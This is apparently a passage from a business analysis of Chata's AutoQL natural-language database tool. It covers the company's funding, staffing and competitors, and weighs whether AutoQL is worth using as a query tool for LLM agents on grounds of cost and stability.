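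In all of these designs, something has to interpret the user's language before exact software can process the request. Chata uses a small model trained for one database, while most of the others use a general-purpose LLM and restrict its choices. No known published test compares AutoQL with any of them.

### Whether Chata can grow fast enough

Bellamkonda and Ikonnikov call Chata's funding "modest by current AI funding standards". Morphocell, a Montreal biotech company, raised far more, but its round is a poor guide to what is normal in Chata's industry because developing liver treatments has very different costs from selling software. BetaKit reported that Morphocell completed a US$50 million Series A in December 2025. The last instalment alone was US$10 million, as much as Chata's whole round.

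If employees cost an average of US$120,000 a year, a staff of 70 costs US$8.4 million a year. Without any revenue, the Series A round would cover that for about 14 months, or the 28 additional people alone for about three years. To pay all 70 from usage fees, Chata would need 67 customers as large as the one in the price comparison.

Building a separate model for each customer could make that kind of growth difficult. If each model takes two employees three months, a pair can handle four customers a year, and adding 67 customers in one year would occupy 34 people, almost half the enlarged staff. Chata has automated part of the work, so it may need far fewer people, but it doesn't publish how many hours a model takes. If the planned spending on sales and marketing brings in more customers, Chata will have more models to build and maintain.

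Bellamkonda and Ikonnikov doubt that 42 people can expand into Chata's chosen markets before better-funded competitors decide that deterministic AI is worth building. Those competitors may not need to build much, because Snowflake and Databricks already hold many companies' data and can add a question box to a service those companies pay for. A bank that used its existing vendor would also avoid reviewing another supplier. The large vendors aren't necessarily cheap, since Watson says Microsoft's customers face a $67,000 "infrastructure tax" before they can use its AI features, but they can sustain price cuts for longer than Chata can.

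Chata's best protection is probably a market too narrow for the large vendors to pursue. The Canton network is one candidate, because Chata already supplies analytics there and shares an investor with the company that created it. If Canton's members store their ledger data in similar tables, Chata could reuse much of its vocabulary and training templates from one member to the next, even though each customer gets its own model. That would also ease the staffing problem.

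### AutoQL as a tool for AI agents

Chata could also benefit from the spread of LLMs if agents built on them called AutoQL for figures. If a manager asked an agent why Alder settled fewer trades in November than in October, the agent could query AutoQL for the monthly totals, the number of failed trades and the average trade size, and then write an explanation. This divides the work sensibly, since AutoQL can't reason about causes. Bellamkonda and Ikonnikov say that it isn't a general reasoning system and that a company trying to predict industry trends needs something else.

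The technical connection looks straightforward. Chata's *FAQs* describes a model that returns the SQL without running it. An agent's software could check that query against the bank's rules and store it before sending it to the database.

Cost isn't a good reason for this arrangement, because the bank pays for the agent's LLM either way. If the agent needs ten figures, AutoQL adds 50 cents. GPT-6.2 Sol could write the same ten queries for nine cents under the light assumption above. Ten heavy queries would cost 70 cents with GPT-6.2 Sol, so AutoQL would save money in that case.

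Stability is a better reason. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol on 22 September and its successor, GPT-6.2 Sol, eight weeks later, on 17 November. A bank that let the agent's LLM write its SQL would have to recheck its important questions after every such change. If AutoQL wrote the SQL instead, the bank could replace the LLM without changing how questions are translated into queries. The new LLM might word its questions differently, but the bank could limit that by giving the agent a list of approved questions to choose from.

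A semantic layer, a set of saved queries, or an open model that the bank runs itself and updates when it chooses would provide much of the same stability. AutoQL would have an advantage over these only if it answered more unexpected questions correctly. A bank could test this by giving the same new questions to two versions of an agent, one that calls AutoQL and one in which the LLM writes SQL using the bank's own definitions, and counting the wrong answers from each.
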